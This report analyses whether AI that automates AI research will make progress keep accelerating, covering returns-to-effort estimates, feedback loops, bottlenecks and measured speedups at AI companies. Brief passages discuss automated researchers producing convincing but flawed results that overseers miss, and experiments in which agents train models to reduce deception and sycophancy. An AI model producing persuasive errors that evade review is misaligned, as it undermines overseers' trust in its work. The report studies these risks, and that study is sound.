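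## Whether faster research keeps feeding itself

AI that speeds up research also improves the AI that does the next round of research. If this feedback is strong enough, a research multiplier of 3 soon becomes 10, and the middle phase is short. If it is too weak, each improvement still helps produce the next, but the acceleration fades unless companies keep adding chips.

With a fixed stock of chips, faster research keeps feeding itself only if *r* is above 1, where *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The taste-only singularity in the AI Futures Model is a version of the same test. Most central estimates are near 1, and the data behind them are too poor to show whether *r* is above or below 1.

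### Estimates from past progress

Forecasters estimate *r* from the record of human researchers. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects measurements of how quickly AI software has become more efficient. In 2019, training an image-recognition system to a fixed level took 1/44 of the compute it had taken in 2012, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months in translation and every 25 days in the video game Dota, though these analyses were rougher and covered shorter periods. For training language models, Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14. The number of tokens a dollar buys at a given level of performance has doubled about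 every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson's overall estimate is that efficiency doubles about every six months for language models.

Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If efficiency doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year, which would make *r* between 1.3 and 2. But this calculation attributes all the efficiency gains to staff growth, although compute for experiments also grew quickly. An AI workforce can multiply the labour but not the chips, so the *r* relevant to a software-only explosion is lower.

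*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* puts several estimates side by side.

| Estimate | *r* |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, computer chess | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI, linear programming | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, training image-recognition systems on the ImageNet data | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, AI software | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Eth and Davidson, AI software | 0.5 to 2 |

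Epoch AI's four values measure only efficiency. New abilities also matter, so Davidson and Houlden raised their estimate considerably to include them, then lowered it to account for limited experiment compute and other constraints. Eth and Davidson's range also accounts for limited compute. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration if people did nothing to slow it.

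All the evidence about language models comes from years in which training compute also grew very quickly, and some algorithmic improvements may help only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models but 2.5 times for frontier models. In the extreme case, a better algorithm doesn't help until a company has more compute. Past progress would then be weak evidence of how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips.

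### Feedback between industries

Besides software, AI could improve chip technology and chip production. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* puts *r* at about 4 for chip technology and gives it about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. For chip production, which would need robots to build the factories, the paper's estimate is about 80%. In its model, the *r* values of loops that run together add up, so it gives about 75% for software and chip technology combined and about 90% for all three. But an acceleration that depends on new chips and factories would unfold more slowly.

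In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the general condition under which a network of industries that improve one another grows explosively, meaning that its growth rate keeps rising.

Two feedback loops that are weak on their own can be strong together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that making software 1% better raises the flow of new software improvements by 0.8% and the flow of chip improvements by 0.3%, and that making chips 1% better raises the flow of chip improvements by 0.8% and of software improvements by 0.3%. If only software gets 1% better, its flow of improvements rises by less than 1%, so its growth rate falls. If both get 1% better, the flow in each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise. With more industries, these percentages can be put in a matrix, and growth becomes explosive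 if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 1.1 in this example, is above 1.

Faster research also feeds itself through money, because higher output pays for more research. When Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point at which growth in the equations becomes infinite. Real growth cannot become infinite, so the six years only indicate how fast the process would go. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

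So growth can be explosive in the mathematical sense and still take several years. Someone who expects faster research to keep feeding itself can therefore expect a softer takeoff.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the software loop as it currently stands. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires

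$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *r* is the return to research effort of all kinds, including experiment compute. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research effort from AI that scores one point higher, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (a factor of *e*).

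They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5 from how scores rise with training compute, assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as doubling compute. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point in score raises research effort by at least 15%.

Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, compounded continuously, seven points triple research effort, which is just enough to triple efficiency again in the same time. If each point adds less, people and chips have to supply the rest of the extra effort.

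There is little evidence on how much each point speeds up research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely too high, and faster engineering raises total research effort by less than it raises engineers' own output. If the true gain was 2x, that is about 4% a point.

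These figures are averages, and the return has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the return over those nine points would have been at the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If research effort still triples every year and the 6.5 stays the same, the formula gives quite different results depending on which estimate is used.

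| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5x (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x (pretraining, used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x (all algorithmic progress) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x (all algorithmic progress, a higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of *r*, the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues take as an upper limit would be enough to reach the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now more than triples each year without a matching rise in the pace of progress, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

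The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress would not show whether faster research keeps feeding itself either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

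Growth in revenue could help a loop that is too weak on its own. Better AI brings in more money, which buys compute for training, experiments and AI researchers. Better AI also generates more data. In the version of the model that includes these effects, their contributions add to that of the software loop. At 9% a point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to contribute at least 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the strength of the economic loops, and they expect the larger ones to be slower than the software loop.

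### Accelerations that stall

A feedback loop that is strong enough to sustain itself today can weaken later. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which they think is likely to cause "growth spurts" in AI progress.

Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain to only 1.98x, and the gain can never exceed 2x. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of working time. Some processes also have their own limits. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

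The processes most likely to improve first are those where checking whether a change worked takes little compute, such as making a trained model run faster. Testing a new architecture takes much more, so a spurt could end when most of the remaining improvements need tests that large. Progress would speed up again only if AI learned to make those improvements as well.

Another problem is that standard models assume every doubling of the number of researchers, human or AI, speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test changes in sequence. He therefore caps useful research effort at the amount that people and AI can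 currently divide up and coordinate.

If the ability to coordinate grows as fast as the AI workforce, this limit has no effect. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising indefinitely. An *r* above 1 in past data is compatible with all three outcomes.

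Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when AI replaces people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. He adds that AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by developing better taste. He thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, but that nobody can predict its timing from growth rates alone.

### A lasting speed-up without an explosion

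Full automation can make progress much faster even if *r* is too low for an explosion, as Greenblatt argued. The feedback formula in Davidson's speed-up calculator follows from a short piece of algebra.

Suppose that research effort combines labour and compute, with weights *α* and *β* that add up to 1. Under steady growth, software efficiency *S* grows at the rate

$$g_S = r\,(\alpha\, g_L + \beta\, g_K)$$

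where $g_L$ is the growth rate of research labour and $g_K$ that of compute. Before automation, labour grows because companies hire people. After automation, AI labour grows at a rate $g_N$ because of added compute, plus $g_S$ because of better software. Replacing $g_L$ with $g_N + g_S$ and solving for $g_S$ gives

$$g_S = \frac{r\,(\alpha\, g_N + \beta\, g_K)}{1 - \alpha r}$$

The product *αr* is the returns parameter for labour alone, with the number of chips held fixed. If it is 0.5, each improvement in software leads to another half as large, which leads to another a quarter as large as the first, and so on. Together they add up to twice the first improvement (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2). If *αr* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and progress explodes.

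A reply to Greenblatt, apparently by Davidson, gives an example in which labour and compute matter equally and used to grow at the same rate. Once AI supplies the labour, labour grows twice as fast, even before any gains from better software. That alone makes software improve 1.5 times as fast. With *αr* at two-thirds, feedback multiplies this by 3, to 4.5x. If software accounts for half of ordinary AI progress and compute keeps growing as before, AI as a whole improves about 2.75 times as fast. With *αr* at 0.5, the results are 3x for software and 2x overall. The reply summarises these results as software progress 3 to 5 times as fast and overall progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

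| *αr* | Effect of feedback | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 3x | 2x |
| 0.67 | 3x | 4.5x | 2.75x |
| 0.8 | 5x | 7.5x | 4.25x |
| 0.9 | 10x | 15x | 8x |

A pace of 2x to 3x may therefore be both a stage on the way to full automation and the pace at which progress settles afterward. In the earlier example of a 12-year transition, the last six years' worth of progress would take two to three years at that pace. Anyone who judged only by the pace might think humans were still holding back research when AI was already doing all of it.

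The speed-up depends heavily on *αr*, which is hard to measure. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, a change well within the range of published estimates, more than doubles the overall pace. The formula also describes only the steady pace that progress eventually settles into. Switching to a huge AI workforce causes a one-time jump in research effort, which can make progress faster in the first year or two, though earlier AI will already have produced some of those gains.

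Partial automation feeds back in the same way. If a point on the Epoch index is worth 9% more research effort and stays worth that much, the loop's strength of 0.56 would eventually make growth about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback. A middle phase of the kind Aschenbrenner described does not require self-sustaining acceleration.

All of these speed-ups assume that compute keeps growing at its present rate. Greenblatt warns that compute growth may have slowed considerably by the time AI automates research. In the formula, the growth of the AI workforce depends on compute, so if compute grew half as fast, every pace in the table would halve. With *αr* at 0.5, overall progress would then be as fast as today, even though AI did all the research. That would still be much faster than human researchers could manage with the same slow growth in compute.

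Another participant in the discussion with Greenblatt doubted that full automation would bring any speed-up. They argued that current models think quickly but learn deep new skills only when developers train the next version, so research that requires learning many new things one after another would go no faster than model releases. Someone replied that AI able to do everything within the present approach would also have to be reasonably good at finding significant advances, and could probably find a way to learn faster. Both claims are about AI that does not exist yet, but the formula does assume that fast AI labour can fully replace human labour, which the objection calls into question.

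### Why a multiplier of 270x can mean two years of progress

A very high research multiplier does not by itself imply very fast progress. Greenblatt looked at a simulated run of the AI Futures Model that narrowly misses an explosion driven by software alone. In the year after full automation, the research multiplier rises from 24x to 270x, yet AI advances only slightly more than it would in two years at the ordinary rate.

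By the simple calendar-time rule, a year with such multipliers would contain about 100 years of research at the human pace. This is far more than "two years of progress" because the two figures use different baselines. The multiplier compares AI with unaided humans who start from the same advanced software, while "two years of progress" compares the pace with the recent past, when improvements were easier to find and companies were adding staff and compute.

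The pace of software progress depends on the ratio of new research to all the research done so far. In a run that barely misses an explosion, the two grow at nearly the same rate. If the AI researchers make the accumulated stock of research about 11 times larger in a year, they need to do about 11 times as much new research to keep up the pace. The multiplier also rises about elevenfold, because the same amount of work by a human team now increases the stock by only about an eleventh of the percentage it did before.

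If software accounts for half of ordinary progress, a little over two years of progress in one year means software improves somewhat more than three times as fast as usual. On these rough numbers, if that pace holds all year, humans working alone would manage about an eighth of the usual software pace at the start of the year and about a ninetieth at the end.

Even in this run, AI goes from automating all AI research to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task in a bit less than a year. Greenblatt suspects that the model modestly underestimates such speed-ups, because outside coding it omits the gains from AI researchers' speed and numbers and from companies switching to research that needs little compute. If he is right, the step from automated research to expert-level AI could take less than a year without any explosion, although the further step to superintelligence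 might still take several years.

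## What separates automated engineering from automated research

By mid-2026, AI agents could do all the engineering in a small research project without human help, but experts rejected the resulting research. The middle phase ends when AI can also decide what to investigate, notice that an approach has failed and judge whether a result matters. Forecasters disagree about what AI still needs to do this, and depending on the answer, the phase could end years earlier or later.

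### Unhobbling or another generation

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expected either some further unhobbling or another generation of models to be enough.

Unhobbling starts from a model that already exists, so it can take as little as a few weeks. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model further after pretraining, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's testing does not mention this. Finding out what to add is harder. Developers could apply step-by-step reasoning as soon as someone had shown that it worked, but nobody can schedule the next such discovery.

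A new generation of models takes longer. Aschenbrenner estimates in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that effective compute grew about 100,000-fold over the two generations from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about 300-fold per generation. At his usual rate of tenfold a year, another step of that size takes two and a half years. AI help speeds up only the software half of this growth, so a research multiplier of 2 would shorten the step to 20 months and a multiplier of 3 to 15 months. If a model with ten times the effective compute is enough, the step takes a year without AI help, eight months at 2x and six months at 3x. The company then still has to finish training the model, and Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that a big training run took months.

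Companies release new versions much more often than once a generation. Kirgis and colleagues ran an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 around June 2026, and by 10 August they were planning to repeat it with Opus 5. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, effective compute increases by only about 50% in two months, so most releases are probably small steps.

### Four possible gaps

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher into four cases. The last three columns of the table below convert their median human-only times into calendar time. One column assumes the research multiplier stays at 2, another assumes it stays at 3, and another assumes it rises from 5 to 25 as the gap closes, as in their forecast.

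| What the superhuman coder still lacks | Probability | Human-only time | Wait at a steady 2x | At a steady 3x | At 5x rising to 25x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | 0 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New training environments that need no more compute than the coder's | 25% | 2 years | 1 year | 8 months | 2 months |
| New training environments that need much more compute | 30% | about 5 years | 2.5 years | 20 months | 6 months |
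| A scientific advance | 30% | about 5 years | 2.5 years | 20 months | 6 months |

A training environment is a set of tasks for a model to practise, with a way of scoring its attempts. For a researcher, the tasks might include managing a team of AI coders, replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. If training were cheap, human engineers would take one to four years to build and test such environments. The process would take longer if the AI had to practise on big projects, with large teams doing what would be years of human work, because the company couldn't afford the training until better algorithms brought the cost down.

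Automating research would require a scientific advance if current methods can't produce a good researcher no matter how much practice the AI gets. That could be because research requires learning from very few examples in a way that coding doesn't, or because there is no reliable way to score research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect people to need years, but not decades, to solve such a problem. Their example is the progress in game-playing AI from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which learns from far less experience. They say this step took about a decade, but it took about six years.

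Aschenbrenner's two routes roughly match the two kinds of training environment, which together get 55% of the probability. He did not expect a scientific obstacle, which gets 30%.

Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's distribution and multipliers, the gap has about a 9% chance of lasting more than a calendar year over all four cases. At a steady 3x, the chance is about 55%, and at a steady 2x, about 70%. The chance that it lasts more than three years is about 12% at 3x and 25% at 2x. So someone can accept all their guesses about how hard the remaining research is and still expect a middle phase of one to three years if they think AI will help less along the way.

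Whether the research speed multiplier stays flat matters as much as where it starts. If AI's judgement improves a little with each version, people can hand over more decisions each time, and research speeds up before the gap between automated engineering and automated research closes. If one missing ability holds research back, the multiplier could stay near 2x or 3x until AI gains that ability.

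These waits assume fixed hardware. If compute growth kept contributing as much as human software research does, closing the gap that needs more compute would take about 20 months at 2x and 15 months at 3x. But AI that speeds up research by only 2x may also still lack some of the coding ability of a superhuman coder.

The probabilities also depend on the assumption that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland think most obstacles that would prevent AI from doing research in 2027 would also prevent it from coding that well, so the coder's arrival would suggest that few deep obstacles remain. Anyone who thinks AI could become superhuman at coding while such an obstacle remained should put the probability that a scientific advance is needed above 30%.

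### Why research taste may be harder to train

All the researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* predicted that automation over the next five years would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. They named open-ended planning, deep reasoning and novelty among the obstacles to further automation.

A coding model can write a program and run tests that show within minutes whether it works. Testing a research idea may take a long and expensive experiment, and a bad result might mean that the idea was wrong, the code had a bug or the experiment was too small. A good result might not carry over to a larger model.

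Unnoticed mistakes are another problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety work includes many tasks that are hard to define and supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. The same problem could affect training for research taste in general, because a model learns to make more convincing mistakes if its judges reward them.

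Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest getting around slow feedback by giving a model only information from before a certain date and asking it to predict the breakthroughs of the next six months. Developers can check the predictions immediately because the experiments are already done. But this gives feedback only on ideas that people chose to try, and good taste is valuable partly for choosing ideas they didn't try.

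Better environments probably won't cause a sudden jump either. Redwood Research (2025) argues that they already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements are part of the existing trend. If so, they are a reason to expect progress to continue at about its present pace, which is slower than a sharp takeoff requires.

Research taste may nevertheless arrive together with coding skill. Good engineers and good scientists both have to make plans and notice when they are stuck, and they may differ mainly in what they know. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They expect the first superhuman coder's research taste to be at about the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. Its coding skill could make up for some weakness in judgement, and they think AI might match the company's median researcher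 overall up to three months before it became a superhuman coder. In the AI Futures Model, research taste likewise improves as effective compute grows, without a separate breakthrough.

Code can also be hard to grade, because tests can't fully show whether a program is secure or does what the scientist in charge intended. A superhuman coder must have learned to handle such tasks somehow, and the same methods might work for research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes much of modern science as choosing a direction, running experiments and checking the results, and argues that current AI systems are already getting good at these skills.

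### Research with a score to improve

When feedback is fast and clear, agents can already do useful research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with harmful requests. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and Chen was also in its fellows programme.

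Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Separate software then scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents tried again. Each test score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

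For all ten behaviours, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

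The comparison was unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

They also compared 30 runs started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, but every agent had first read the published literature, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas. The agents also tended to converge on the same approach, as Lambert expects of copies of one model. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own truthful answers, but their scores kept rising.

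In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, and the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is a small example of AI improving its own successor. The result covers only the ten behaviours, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

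An agent can make up for mediocre taste with many attempts if each attempt is quick. Five agents that split 150 attempts evenly need 30 rounds, which take 15 hours of training time at half an hour each. The same 30 rounds would take seven months if each experiment took a week, and two and a half years if each took a month. Chen and colleagues expect this difficulty with failures that appear only when a model works for days. They propose training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, which would amount to giving it research taste.

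### Open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model on research with no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked agents to write a publishable paper on each question. The agents could not find the answers online. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the subject unusually well, graded the results.

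One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables differ from the expected data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking, money for experiments and full use of a computer with internet access.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Apart from one software bug that Kirgis and colleagues had to fix, they dealt with every technical obstacle themselves. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

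On a six-point scale, the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1, both clear rejections. The original authors thought the agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results and moved on to less ambitious ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called a huge leap.

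The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and correcting details, but never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused.

If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use its judgements as a training signal for research taste. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers under review were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

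Unhobbling might fix some of the failures. The agents forgot instructions over several days, exceeded the page limit and seemed to have little sense of how much they could do in the remaining time. More practice on week-long tasks might correct this. The agents also gave up good ideas too early, which looks more like a lack of research taste, though Kirgis's coauthors disagree about the cause.

Kirgis and colleagues had little success fixing these problems by changing the agents' instructions and supporting software. Telling the agents to explore for longer didn't stop them from committing too early. After the pilot runs, the researchers also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software, but it made broad changes based on single observations, much like the agents' own early commitments. Extended reasoning before acting did help, since pilot runs without it produced even worse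 papers.

In a rerun of the question about tables, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software showed nearly all the same weaknesses, although this one found a realistic dataset. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team could not use Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The original papers had also taken months of work and far more computing power. But a lack of resources was probably not the main cause of failure, since the agents left much of their budget unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choices.

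The same model therefore did well when it had a score to improve and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving scores on known measures, AI could push the research multiplier well above 3x before it has good research taste. If progress depends on people deciding what to measure and when to abandon a project, agents like these would leave research in the 1.5x to 3x phase.

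### Skills that arrive only with a new model

AI might also do the whole research job without doing it quickly. The participant in the discussion with Greenblatt who doubted that full automation would speed up research at all accepts that a language model can think perhaps 200 times as fast as a person. But if the model lacks a deep skill, that skill won't be available until its successor is built, even if AI builds the successor without human help.

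Suppose a line of research requires six new skills, each building on the one before, and a new version of the model appears every four months. The work then takes at least two years, however fast the model thinks. A human researcher who could learn each skill in four months would be just as fast on that part of the work. Routine research would still speed up, but the participant expects its easy gains to run out, especially once compute grows more slowly.

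A commenter in *Sparks of RSI?*, a 2026 online discussion of self-improving AI, argues that reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check is the only current method that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. Notes and better supporting software can't make a model good at chess or fluent in an unfamiliar area of mathematics. The commenter therefore thinks that the most likely route to rapid self-improvement in the near term is for AI to automate this kind of training.

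Kirgis and colleagues cite a result from Epoch AI that fits the argument. Researchers there let several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, keep notes on what they had learned from a complex board game, but the models did not improve even after 30 games. Chen's agents, by contrast, made steady progress over two days, although each attempt began in a fresh session and they had only a memory file and a shared forum to rely on. Without the forum, they closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%, though each figure comes from a single run. Remembering which methods worked is easier than acquiring a new skill, so both results could be typical.

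It was apparently Greenblatt who replied that such AI could probably find a faster way to learn. Greenblatt thought the participant was describing AI that had automated perhaps 98% of AI research, and compared research with engineering, where AI that can replace a research engineer must also be able to do most other software jobs. The participant insisted that the AI in this scenario does automate all research, but slowly.

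How soon AI finds a faster way to learn depends largely on whether finding it requires a long series of new deep skills. If existing skills are enough, AI that thinks much faster than people could find the method soon after full automation, and Greenblatt would be right. If not, the slow-learning AI would first have to work through several versions. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 30% case for a scientific advance involves the same uncertainty, but they count it as a delay before full automation, whereas here the delay comes afterwards.

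The participant gives a 50% chance that a takeoff will have started by 2032 or 2033. The commenter in *Sparks of RSI?* gives about a 10% chance of AGI or self-improving AI each year from 2027 to 2032, and a lower chance after that as growth in compute slows. Another commenter there also thinks the inability to keep learning is the main obstacle, but expects AGI before 2028 because models can already improve themselves in some ways.

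## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

By late 2026, AI was probably making the software side of AI research about twice as fast as it would have been without AI, at least at Anthropic. This puts present systems inside the 1.5x to 3x range, although nobody has measured the speedup directly. The best-controlled experiments cover single programming tasks, while estimates for research as a whole depend on company data that outsiders mostly can't see.

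### Trials with programmers

In a METR study in the spring of 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, who picked 246 tasks, most an hour or two long, from their own to-do lists. As *Not So Fast* describes, the developers predicted how long each task would take, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the developers worked at about 0.84x their speed without it. Yet they thought AI had raised their productivity by 20%.

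According to METR (2026), the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, and the tools the developers used are now out of date. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of employees' beliefs about how fast they work.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but had trouble measuring the gain. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Developers who relied heavily on AI may have been unwilling to do half their tasks without it at the lower rate, and losing them would make the measured gain too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents on different tasks at once, which made it unclear how long each task took. From talking to participants, METR thought it likely that AI helped them more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its data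 "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

### More code, and somewhat more research

Counting output avoids the problem of timing tasks, but the answer depends on which output one counts. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September that AI multiplied coding activity by up to 2.8 but software releases by only 1.3, with no matching rise in downloads.

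The figures from inside AI companies are larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Figures from the code-hosting site GitHub show similar inflation. GitHub recorded about a billion changes in all of 2025 and was on course for 14 billion a year by mid-2026, but it is hard to believe that the world's programmers were getting 14 times as much done.

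Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

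METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code still implies that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with this argument, which assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. In one simple model, a researcher's output is the product of coding and everything else, each raised to the power of its share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If the new code is twice as wordy, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output is 1.6 times as high.

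Claude has improved most at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52x figure mostly reflects how much room for improvement the starting program left, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing it with the human result is more informative, since both started from the same code.

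Claude's judgement has improved less. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, this copy rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore have prevented some mistakes, but it would often have replaced a good decision with a worse one.

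By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. If that 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger, but the 26% share is of little use for estimating it. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at some research tasks of four to eight hours, but people had to step in during more than half of those successes, according to figures the company published in September 2026.

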